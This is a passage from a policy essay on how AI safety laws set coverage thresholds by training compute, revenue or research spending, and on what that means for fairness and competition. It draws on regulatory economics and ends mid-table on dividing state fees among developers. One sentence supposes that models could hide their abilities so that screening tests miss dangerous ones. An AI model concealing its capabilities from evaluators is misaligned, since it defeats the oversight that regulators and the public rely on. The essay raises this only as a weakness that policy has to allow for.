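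Finally, a developer can spread training over many sites. This shouldn't change its legal position, because the laws count operations wherever they take place, but it does make the count harder to check. If a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among six cloud providers, each sees 2 × 10^25, and none alone can tell that the run has passed the American threshold. If several organisations contribute the chips, it may also be unclear which of them is the developer.

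When Anthropic endorsed California's law, it called the 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that the law might not cover some powerful models.

### Harmless models above the threshold

The threshold can also cover a model that couldn't do much damage. A developer with poor methods may use an enormous amount of compute to train a mediocre model. It is also unclear whether the European rules for general-purpose models apply to image and video generators. A video generator trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could cause other kinds of harm, such as fake news footage, but it wouldn't be much help to someone trying to make a virus.

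SB 1047 addressed this too by letting a developer claim an exemption if it determined that its model couldn't cause massive harm and explained its reasons to a new state office. But a developer has an interest in reaching that conclusion, so the office would need staff able to challenge it.

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also imposes the full duties on more safe ones, and raising it does the opposite. In an example with invented figures, developers release 40 large models, 10 of them dangerous. The full duties cost $5 million per model, and a screening test costs $200,000.

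| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties above 10^25 FLOP | 9 | 21 | 1 | $150 million |
| Full duties above 10^26 FLOP | 6 | 4 | 4 | $50 million |
| Screening test above 10^25, full duties for models that fail | 8 | 2 | 2 | $56 million |

The third rule costs $6 million more than the second and misses half as many dangerous models. It imposes a small cost on many developers and a large cost on a few, selected for what their models can do. If a large developer complains of unfair treatment, its models' capabilities are a much better justification than its revenue.

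The table assumes that the test detects eight of the nine dangerous models above 10^25. If models could hide their abilities and the test detected only five, the third rule would miss five dangerous models in total, one more than the simple 10^26 threshold misses. A regulator who doubts the tests has a good reason to keep some duties that don't depend on them.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

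Many models may pass today's high thresholds within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

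They first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold each year. They then assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes by extending the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

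The forecast number of covered models grows faster each year, so most of the new ones would arrive near the end of the period. The forecast is reasonably consistent with the Crowell & Moring projection mentioned earlier, which starts from only a handful of models above 10^26 today. Any count is uncertain because many developers no longer publish their training compute.

The forecast could be wrong for several reasons. The database behind it includes only notable models, such as those with many users or a high training cost, so it probably misses some models. Some models in the forecast may never be available in Europe or the United States. Regulators might also treat companies that modify a model as developers, which would increase the total.

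The forecast counts models, but the fairness question is about developers. If 20 developers each released four large models over the period, the count would be 80. A regulator reading the figures of 165 and 81 should expect much more work, but not 165 new developers to supervise.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, their median forecast is that it would cover a stable 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But a model could fall outside the law just because a competitor had trained a bigger one. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be exempt, although it would be no safer than an identical one covered the year before.

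### Would a threshold of 10^25 cover most of Silicon Valley?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, raised the problem of a low threshold on 17 October 2026 in response to Anthropic's draft federal bill. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that small firms would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

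He has a point about the price of reaching 10^25. Heim assumed that renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs $1.80 an hour, which he called optimistic. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10^25 takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $12.5 million. Kumar and Manning use a forecast in which chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. At that rate, if rental prices per chip stayed the same, the run would cost under $3 million three years later. These figures exclude staff, experiments and failed runs. The Future Society's estimate for a 10^25 model, which includes staff and the purchase of chips, works out at roughly 230 million euros. Even so, a threshold that exempts start-ups today may no longer do so in 2030.

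But the proposal Anthropic published in June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also has a company test. Its rules apply only to developers that pass 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up with a $12.5 million model and $20 million in revenue would fall far below both dollar figures. The bill is a private draft, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the company test to the June framework without saying whether the draft repeats it. Sacks's prediction is very hard to defend if the draft includes the test. Otherwise he has found a serious flaw, which adding the test would fix.

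Even without a company test, "most of Silicon Valley" would be an exaggeration for the next few years. Kumar and Manning's highest estimate is 306 models worldwide by the end of 2028, and many will come from the same firms. Sacks would have a better case if the law treated everyone who adapts a large model as its developer. A start-up that spent $10,000 adapting an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could then owe the same duties as the company that built it. Thousands of firms adapt models like this.

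Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, but for a different reason. Safety advocates were angry because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Sacks's objection applies better to the EU, where no revenue or spending test would exempt a start-up that crossed 10^25.

### How long an exemption stays safe

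Legislators can safely exempt smaller developers as long as those developers can't produce anything as dangerous as the large ones can. Open-weight models shorten that period, because a small firm can download and adapt a model's public parameters and so start with capabilities it could never have afforded to develop.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to catch up with the best closed ones. In 2024 it had put the gap at about a year. Both estimates rely largely on benchmark scores, which may make an open model look closer to the leaders than it is in practical use. Many new models have come out since the 2025 estimate.

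Suppose a large developer discovers in January that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and it adds strong safeguards. If open-weight models lag by three months, one of similar ability appears in April, and users can remove any safeguards it has. If they lag by a year, it appears the following January. Until then, the duties on the large developer prevent misuse, and governments could use the time to improve vaccines or screen orders for dangerous DNA. The duties don't prevent misuse after that.

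The open-weight developer's model might well be above a threshold of 10^26. But if the developer's revenue is under $500 million, no state requires it to have a safety framework. If it publishes the model from another country, the law may be difficult to enforce, even though Americans can download the model.

This makes the heavier duties less fair to a large developer over time. When it is the only one that can build dangerous models, it creates nearly all the risk and has little reason to object to the duties. A year later, perhaps ten other groups have equally dangerous models, and its share of the risk from models at that level may be under a tenth. The heavier duties are still fair for its newest model, which is ahead of everyone else's, but much less clearly fair for its old one.

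### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should regulate companies based on a measure such as their total spending on AI research and development, instead of the training compute of a single model. Many decisions that create risk concern the whole company, such as who can copy the weights, how staff use unreleased models, and what happens when an employee reports a danger. A company can also shift compute between training, heavy use of its models and thousands of experiments, but total spending includes all of these, so the shift wouldn't take it below the threshold.

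The disadvantage is that spending measures wealth at least as much as danger. The table applies four rules to four invented developers.

| Developer | State laws' top tier | Anthropic's June framework | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: 10^27 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion AI research, dangerous model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
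| New laboratory: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $50 million revenue, $2 billion AI research, dangerous model | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Phone maker: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $40 billion revenue but little from AI, $600 million AI research, weak model | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Small firm with a distilled model: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $30 million revenue, $60 million AI research, dangerous model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered, if somebody tests it |

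The states' revenue threshold is the worst at picking out the developers who create the risk. It exempts a dangerous laboratory that has few customers yet and covers a phone maker because it sells a lot of phones. A spending threshold corrects both mistakes, because research spending at least reflects how much AI a company is trying to build. But it would cover a company that spends $2 billion on harmless AI, such as software for sorting photographs, unless the law also had a compute threshold. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by combining the two thresholds, and that may be why it does so.

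Only the test classifies the small firm correctly. But a regulator can't test every model, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to test, and no threshold for compute, revenue or spending would select the small firm's model. Regulators would probably learn about it from a rival, a researcher or an incident. A law could let officials order a test when they have specific evidence about a model, whatever its size. The European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold could serve this purpose.

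Test results also come late, because developers can run some tests during training but can't measure a finished model's abilities before it exists. A thief could steal the weights in the meantime. A threshold based on training compute can require protection from the first day of training. Compute is thus suited to setting security and reporting duties, while test results are suited to deciding on restrictions on release.

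*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under discussion in Congress in early December, including the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three still have to define which models are advanced enough to evaluate.

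### Changing the threshold

Whichever measure a legislature chooses, it will have to adjust the threshold over time. LawAI recommends periodic reviews, a clause explaining the law's purpose, and a designated body with the information and expertise to make changes. The purpose clause matters most, because two reasonable purposes can call for opposite adjustments.

If the threshold is meant to cover the most advanced developers, officials should raise it as training runs grow. Otherwise it will cover firms far behind the leaders, which is Sacks's complaint. If it is meant to cover models that could help someone kill thousands of people, officials should lower it as algorithms improve, because models will need less compute to become equally dangerous. A regulator that doesn't know which purpose the threshold serves could justify either raising or lowering it.

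The EU lets its Commission raise or lower the threshold and cites both algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. Heim thinks the reference to hardware is somewhat misplaced. A more efficient chip makes a run of 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more firms can reach the threshold, but it doesn't make the resulting model more capable. Under the ability-to-pay principle, cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold or excuse poorer firms from some of the cost, but not a reason to assume that the models are safer.

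Yearly reviews would be much better than waiting for a legislature, but they may still be slow. If reviews take place each January and a model with a dangerous new ability appears in February, an open-weight model with the same ability could be circulating by May, assuming a three-month lag. That would be eight months before the next review. An official who could act between reviews, on published evidence and for a limited time, would fill that gap. The FRONTIER Act allows the thresholds to be raised but not lowered, which might satisfy Sacks but wouldn't help with a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

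## Do heavier duties on large firms help or harm competition?

David Sacks warned that small firms would struggle to absorb the cost of a low threshold, which implies that it would harm competition. Others could reasonably predict that duties on only the largest firms would help competition. Suppose a leading laboratory releases each new model three months before its closest rival. If a law makes only the leader wait a month longer, its lead falls to two months, and some customers will wait for the rival's cheaper model.

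Sacks's side can argue, just as plausibly, that heavier duties protect the leading developer from competition. The leader can easily afford an audit and can show the auditor's report to its customers. Suppose a smaller developer could earn an extra $4 million a year by growing past the threshold where the heavier duties begin, but meeting those duties would cost $5 million. It would stop growing, and the leader would have one fewer competitor.

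Heavier duties on large firms can both help and harm competition because they affect smaller firms differently. A developer far below the threshold gains when a law burdens its larger rivals, while one about to cross it has a new reason to stay small.

### How an industry can gain from its own regulation

The classic argument that regulation protects established firms comes from the Chicago economist Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and the rules mainly serve its interests. Economists now call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used that term in the paper.

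Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He used American limits on oil imports to explain why an industry might prefer such rules to cash. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new refiner it attracted. The benefits of import limits could be reserved for existing refiners. By his account, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938, and the federal deposit insurer had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60 percent.

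The same paper has evidence that small firms can benefit from political decisions. The government gave the smallest refineries import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler thought this was typical of industries with many firms, because politicians consider the number of firms as well as their output. The revenue thresholds in the American AI laws look much more like the refinery quotas than like the airline board. California's legislators raised the threshold in their bill before passing it.

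Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong, as a critic in ProMarket argues. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. American drug companies, for example, must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective. Patients benefit, but an established company can pay for the trials much more easily than a small one, even if nobody wrote the rule to give it that advantage.

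### Raising a rival's costs

A company can drive out competitors by selling below cost, but it loses money while it does so. Salop and Scheffman (1983) describe a cheaper method in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. If a company can raise its rivals' costs, they produce less and it can raise its own price immediately. Advertising races, exclusive contracts and regulation can all have this effect. A compulsory product standard may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing, perhaps because its products already meet the standard.

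The strategy pays if the market price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. When the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the price rise in their model is

Δc ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × f)).

Here Δc is the increase in what it costs the small rivals to produce one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy ε percent less and the small rivals supply f percent more. Suppose a standard adds $2 to the rivals' cost per unit, the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, ε is 1 and f is 2. The price then rises by about 89 cents, and the dominant firm gains if the standard adds less than that to its own average cost.

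If the law instead exempts the small rivals, Δc is zero, the price doesn't rise, and the dominant firm only adds to its own costs. A large developer that wanted to hurt its small competitors would therefore have no reason to ask for a law that exempts them.

It might still hope to hurt competitors just above the threshold. Most of the American duties impose fixed costs, which put little pressure on prices. But Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough rise in average cost can make some firms leave the market and stop others from entering. Ashgrove, with revenue of $520 million, would be much more exposed to this than Anthropic, as would a start-up above the European threshold.

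A law can also make customers prefer the leading developer. Suppose a bank is choosing between two models of similar quality. The larger developer can show the published summary of its Illinois audit, while the smaller one is exempt and has nothing comparable. If the bank's lawyers choose the larger developer for that reason, the smaller one loses a sale because of its exemption. It could pay for a voluntary audit, but that would use up most of the money the exemption saved it.

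### The economic case for lighter rules

Fixed costs are the main reason economists give for treating small firms differently. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter* (2004), gives the example of a rule that requires one portable toilet for every 50 outdoor workers. A firm with one worker still needs a whole toilet, so it pays as much as a firm with 50. But the benefits of regulation usually grow with the size of the firm.

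Suppose a hygiene rule costs every bakery $10,000 a year plus 1 cent a loaf, and prevents illness that would cost 3 cents a loaf. A bakery that sells a million loaves a year spends $20,000 to prevent $30,000 of illness. One that sells 100,000 spends $11,000 to prevent $3,000. The rule is worth having only for bakeries that sell more than 500,000 loaves a year, so society is better off if the others are exempt.

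*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) reaches a similar conclusion for a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they cause, when the tax is expensive to collect. If compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, lighter rules for small firms can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off.

Bradford is more cautious once he considers the practical difficulties. Officials have to define and measure size, and firms may reorganise to qualify for the exemption. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, a survey for the Australian Treasury, likewise find that a tiered approach can increase the net benefit of regulation but can also discourage small firms from growing.

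The bakery argument fits frontier AI badly in one respect, because a small bakery can make only its own customers ill, while a small developer's model could help start an epidemic among people who have never used it. The benefit of testing a model depends much more on what it can do than on how many people pay for it.

### When a law exempts almost nobody

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies handle personal data. It imposes nearly the same duties on firms of every size, so it shows what can happen to competition without an exemption for small firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors. Throughout 2018, they used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from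 France and record which vendors each site used.

A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors on average. They were more likely to keep the big vendors than the small ones, so market concentration, a measure of how much a few firms dominate, rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained the most. A firm can gain market share without winning new customers. If a website uses Google and four small vendors and then drops one of the small ones, Google's share of that site's vendors rises from 20 to 25 percent.

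By the end of 2018, the number of ties and the concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Websites first cut the number of advertising vendors they used by 24 percent, and at the end of the year they were still using 6 percent fewer. Concentration among these vendors rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent higher in December.

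Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later figures because they had no clean comparison group and websites had been adding vendors for years. Regulators also issued no fines to this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have stopped worrying. The study does not cover prices. It is good evidence that the largest vendors gained in the short term, but only weak evidence that the gain was permanent.

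The most important difference here between the American AI laws and the GDPR is that the American laws spare small firms the heavy duties. Europe's rules for general-purpose models are closer to the GDPR, at least for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But under either system, customers could still favour large vendors, as websites did after the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues suggest that business customers may do this because they expect a better product or less legal risk, and a bank choosing between two AI models might have the same reasons.

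### Firms that stop just below the line

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms usually falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulged just below 50 employees and dropped sharply at 50, and there were fewer large firms than the smooth curve would predict. The researchers fitted a model of the economy to this pattern and concluded that the rules cost firms above the threshold the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would.

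In the model, an exemption from the rules can help small competitors and still leave the country poorer. If wages can fall freely, small firms' profits rise by about 7 percent, because they pay lower wages and avoid the rules. Wages fall by more than 1 percent, and so do large firms' profits. GDP falls by 1.3 percent because too many people work for less productive firms. With French wages, which can't easily fall, GDP falls by 3.4 percent, mostly because of unemployment.

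But many of the firms at 49 employees may have been larger than they reported. The figures came from tax returns, in which employers report their own headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted the workers from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike disappeared. About half of the firms just below the threshold under-reported their size, against roughly 70 percent of those just above it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared workforce passed 49, so having a council depended more on a firm's declared size than on its actual size.

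*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, a working paper by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), suggests that the threshold may have had only limited effects on growth. Garicano and colleagues had considered evasion and thought their results held despite it. But the payroll records are hard to dismiss, and they make a loss of 3.4 percent of GDP look too high.

The AI laws use two numbers, company revenue and training compute. Accountants and tax inspectors check revenue, but the developer itself usually counts its training compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right, but a developer can legally avoid Europe's presumption of systemic risk by trimming a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to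 9.9 × 10^24, which would produce a model that is almost as capable. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by Cohere, a smaller AI developer, warned of this kind of gaming.

American stock market rules are the closest match to the AI laws in what they require, which is mainly disclosure and internal controls. Many apply only once a company's public float, the value of its shares held by outside investors, passes a threshold. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found unusually many companies just below several of these thresholds. According to Columbia Business School, they compared the distribution of company sizes with that in the years before each rule, and inferred the rule's cost from how many companies avoided it by staying below the threshold.

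A working-paper version of the study estimated the total cost of various disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of market value for the median public company, or about $20 million for a company worth $500 million. The costs deterred private companies from going public more than they led listed companies to leave the stock market. This is some evidence that such rules discourage newcomers more than established firms, although the rules explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of public companies.

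*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* reports a weaker effect around one threshold, a float of $75 million. Companies did not bunch below it before Congress tightened the rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They bunched modestly from 2003 to 2009 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2015. According to the study, bunching alone can't reveal the cost of a rule, because nobody can observe how much a company spends to keep its float low. If staying small is expensive, few companies will do it even when the rule is a heavy burden.

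### How wide is the cliff for an AI developer?

Suppose a developer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. The table shows how much revenue it would need for crossing the states' $500 million threshold to be worthwhile.

| Yearly cost of the top-tier duties | Revenue at which crossing pays |
|---|---|
| $5 million | $525 million |
| $20 million | $600 million |
| $100 million | $1 billion |

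If the duties cost $5 million and profit is 20% of sales, a firm that could reach $510 million in sales would do better to stop at $500 million, because the extra sales would add only $2 million in profit. But a firm that could reach $800 million would give up $60 million in profit to save the $5 million. Successful AI companies grow so quickly that few will spend long between $500 million and $525 million, where holding back sales would be worthwhile. Firms are more likely to postpone a few contracts, which would usually delay the duties by only a year.

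If compliance costs $100 million a year, the threshold would be a serious obstacle to growth. How much it discourages growth depends on the cost estimates, which are very uncertain. Too few developers are near the threshold for researchers to look for a cluster of firms just below it, like the one in the French tax data, so they will have to ask the companies or read their internal documents.

The duties also give a growing firm a slight incentive to sell to a larger one. If Ashgrove grows to $520 million on its own, it must build its own compliance department and pay for its own audit. If an existing large frontier developer buys it, much of that work is already done. Saving a few million dollars a year won't decide the sale of a company worth billions, but much heavier duties might.

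### A bank that the stricter rules left out

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on American banks with more than $50 billion in assets, including tougher stress tests. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how much to require of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Supporters of the change said the old threshold burdened regional banks with rules meant for Wall Street and made it harder for them to compete. According to Peltzman's account in Conversable Economist, Dodd-Frank also pushed many small banks out of the market, even though its strictest rules never applied to them.

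Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers but also concluded that weaker standards and less assertive supervision after 2018 had contributed. The older rules might not have saved the bank, because it lost heavily when interest rates rose and the stress tests of the time were mostly based on falling rates.

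The collapse hurt the regional banks that the exemption was supposed to help. Depositors moved their money out of similar banks, and in May First Republic failed and JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, bought it. The federal deposit insurer later charged the industry about $16 billion for protecting uninsured depositors at two failed banks, nearly all of it from banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The largest banks therefore helped pay for the failure of a bank that had lighter rules than theirs, though JPMorgan also gained a competitor's business.

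The banking case is the closest to AI in its stakes, because one firm's failure can destroy confidence in the rest. If an exempt developer caused a disaster, legislators might well impose strict rules on all developers, and the largest could survive those rules most easily. A careless exemption can therefore reduce competition. The banking threshold was also better designed than the one for AI, since a bank's assets, unlike a developer's revenue, are a fair guide to the damage its failure would do.

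### Which companies backed the laws?

Companies' positions on the laws do not divide neatly by size. If the laws simply favored the largest developers, we would expect all of those companies to support them and smaller firms to oppose them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, while technology trade groups, including the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it. OpenAI took a position in between, asking Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

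OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of New York's RAISE Act after the governor signed it in December 2025. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were funding Leading the Future, a political group that aimed to defeat the act's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups that the laws exempt, but it has also invested in OpenAI and would lose from rules on large developers too. Its opposition therefore doesn't clearly show that small firms expect to be hurt. Cohere's objection in 2024 is easier to read as a smaller developer's view. It worried that regulators would scrutinize models above a threshold too heavily, although it thought that hardly any existing model had reached one.

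Transformer argued, by contrast, that compute thresholds protect competition. If governments dropped them and judged every model by its capabilities, every start-up would have to pay for tests that only the largest companies can afford, which would entrench the leaders. This argument is strong against testing every model in full but weaker against a cheap screening test.

Politicians haven't divided neatly either. The sponsor of Utah's failed HB 286, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who used to work in sales at Google. According to Broadband Breakfast, he earlier wrote a state law requiring social media companies to let users move their data to rival services, so he seems unlikely to have sponsored HB 286 to protect the big technology companies.

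Fiefia was also one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter in June 2026 opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. They warned that the technology industry would almost certainly use such a clause in court to get state rules struck down. Companies can gain from blocking a law as well as from shaping one, so opposing regulation is no better evidence than supporting it that they are acting in the public interest.

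### Anthropic's draft and the charge of capture

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that it had supported an exemption for smaller firms in SB 53. Anthropic faced the same accusation a year later, when it circulated its own federal bill, the AEGIS Act.

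Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the draft would override certain state laws, and says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." Anthropic could answer that its bill is a strong federal law. A spokesperson said that it would let the government block or deter dangerous releases and would require testing, publication, independent evaluation and a robust security programme. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, but he also judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If he is right, Anthropic would be asking the states to give up powers in return for a weaker law than one already before Congress.

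That criticism is stronger than the claim that Anthropic wants to keep out start-ups. The company test in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt start-ups, so under the formula for raising rivals' costs, Anthropic gains nothing from them. A company can also benefit from regulation when one milder law replaces several strict ones, and every large developer would share that benefit. Anthropic would also gain relative to its largest rivals if it already does most of what the bill requires and they don't.

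Anthropic's relations with the federal government make regulatory capture less likely, at least for now. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company seeking a friendly regulator would not normally give more power to an administration that had just done this. However, it might selfishly but reasonably prefer a statute with written limits to orders that arrive without warning.

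We can judge the bill without settling Anthropic's motives. A rule that makes the largest developers take equal care removes the advantage of skimping on safety, so a developer that already takes care will naturally support it. Signs of regulatory capture would be a low threshold with no company test, a licence that only established firms could realistically obtain, or a regulator that relied on the leading companies for its staff and technical standards.

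### Competitors that the laws may not reach

Heavier duties may also affect competition with developers abroad, above all in China. Some argue that if American developers must bear costs that Chinese ones avoid, customers and technical leadership will move to China, and the world will be no safer.

The laws do reach some foreign companies. Europe's rules cover any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The GDPR has a similar reach and has been effective against companies with a large European business. Johnson and colleagues report that the French regulator fined three American companies, with Google fined €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, then Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue, which may explain why websites with only a few European visitors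 cut more vendors than those with many.

A state has much less power over a company that earns nothing there. If a Chinese laboratory publishes an open-weight model and sells no service in New York, the state has no sales to block and probably no assets to seize. China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, but its rules deal largely with the content the services produce and much less with catastrophic risk.

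The size of the disadvantage depends on what the law requires. A framework and an audit costing $5 million a year would barely affect the largest American developers, so a Chinese rival would gain almost nothing. But a five-month wait after training could let an open-weight rival reach the market first, since Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about three months behind.

The argument about China also gives no reason to move duties from large American developers to small ones, because a small firm that had to delay its release would lose customers to foreign rivals too. Some safety duties also protect a country's lead. Developers that guard the weights of an unreleased American model, for example, make it harder to steal them, and a theft could give a foreign competitor the benefit of years of work.

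## Could others share the cost while the few do the work?

Only the developer can change its model, so it has to do much of the safety work, but others can pay for some of it. Similarly, when a cattle disease threatens a county, only the farmer can bring in his herd for vaccination, but the county can pay the vet.

Outside money can also do harm. If the county compensates the farmer in full for every cow that falls ill, he has less reason to vaccinate. If he chooses and pays the vet who certifies his herd's health, the vet has a reason to certify it even when cows are sick. If the scheme's paperwork costs more than the vaccine, the county should drop the scheme. Any way of sharing the cost of AI safety can likewise weaken developers' incentive to be careful, make auditors depend on the firms they audit, or cost too much to run.

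| Arrangement | Who acts | Who pays | Principle it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing body | Government testers, with the developer's help | Taxpayers | Benefit |
| State fee | A state office | Large frontier developers | Ability to pay |
| Audit bought by the firm | A private auditor | The audited firm | Polluter pays |
| Levy on all frontier developers | Auditors or officials | Every developer, by compute or revenue | Polluter pays if by compute, ability to pay if by revenue |
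| Pooled liability | Each developer | All developers together, after an accident | Polluter pays, applied to the industry |
| Matched research funding | Research teams | Developers and taxpayers | Benefit |
| Certification in return for legal protection | The developer and a private certifier | The developer, and victims who can no longer sue it | None clearly |

### Testing at the taxpayer's expense

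The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. That is about £1 per British resident. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less. Even counting non-profit testers, probably only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety tests of frontier AI.

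Taxpayers gain from these tests, but so do people in countries that contribute nothing. Governments have started to share the work, and in July 2025 eight of them and the European Commission announced a joint evaluation of AI agents.

A developer might cut its own testing if a public institute will find the problems for free, so public tests are safer as a second check than as a replacement for the developer's own. Even an institute that doesn't need the developer's money usually needs its permission to test a model. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside assessors may soften their findings to keep access to future models. A legal right of access, like the European Commission's power to evaluate models itself, would remove that pressure.

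Government testing could also replace some of a firm's own compliance work. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would allow a developer to meet one of the bill's requirements by having a federal agency evaluate its models. The developer would save money but would have to give officials access to its models.

### Fees and levies

New York added its fee late. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law had one. Illinois added its fee in amendments that drew on requests from the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and others, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

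New York's charge covers both the direct and indirect costs of the office, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the agency estimates its costs for the current year and adds any deficit from earlier years, so it has little financial reason to limit its spending.

Neither act specifies how to calculate each developer's share, so the method a state picks could matter a good deal. Suppose the office costs $3 million a year and supervises three of the invented developers from the comparison of thresholds. The established laboratory has $20 billion in revenue and a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The new laboratory has $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The phone maker has $40 billion in revenue, little of it from AI, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

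| Developer | State fee, equal shares | State fee, by revenue | Levy on all three, by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | $1.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| New laboratory | Nothing | Nothing | $600,000 |
| Phone maker | $1.5 million | $2 million | $400,000 |

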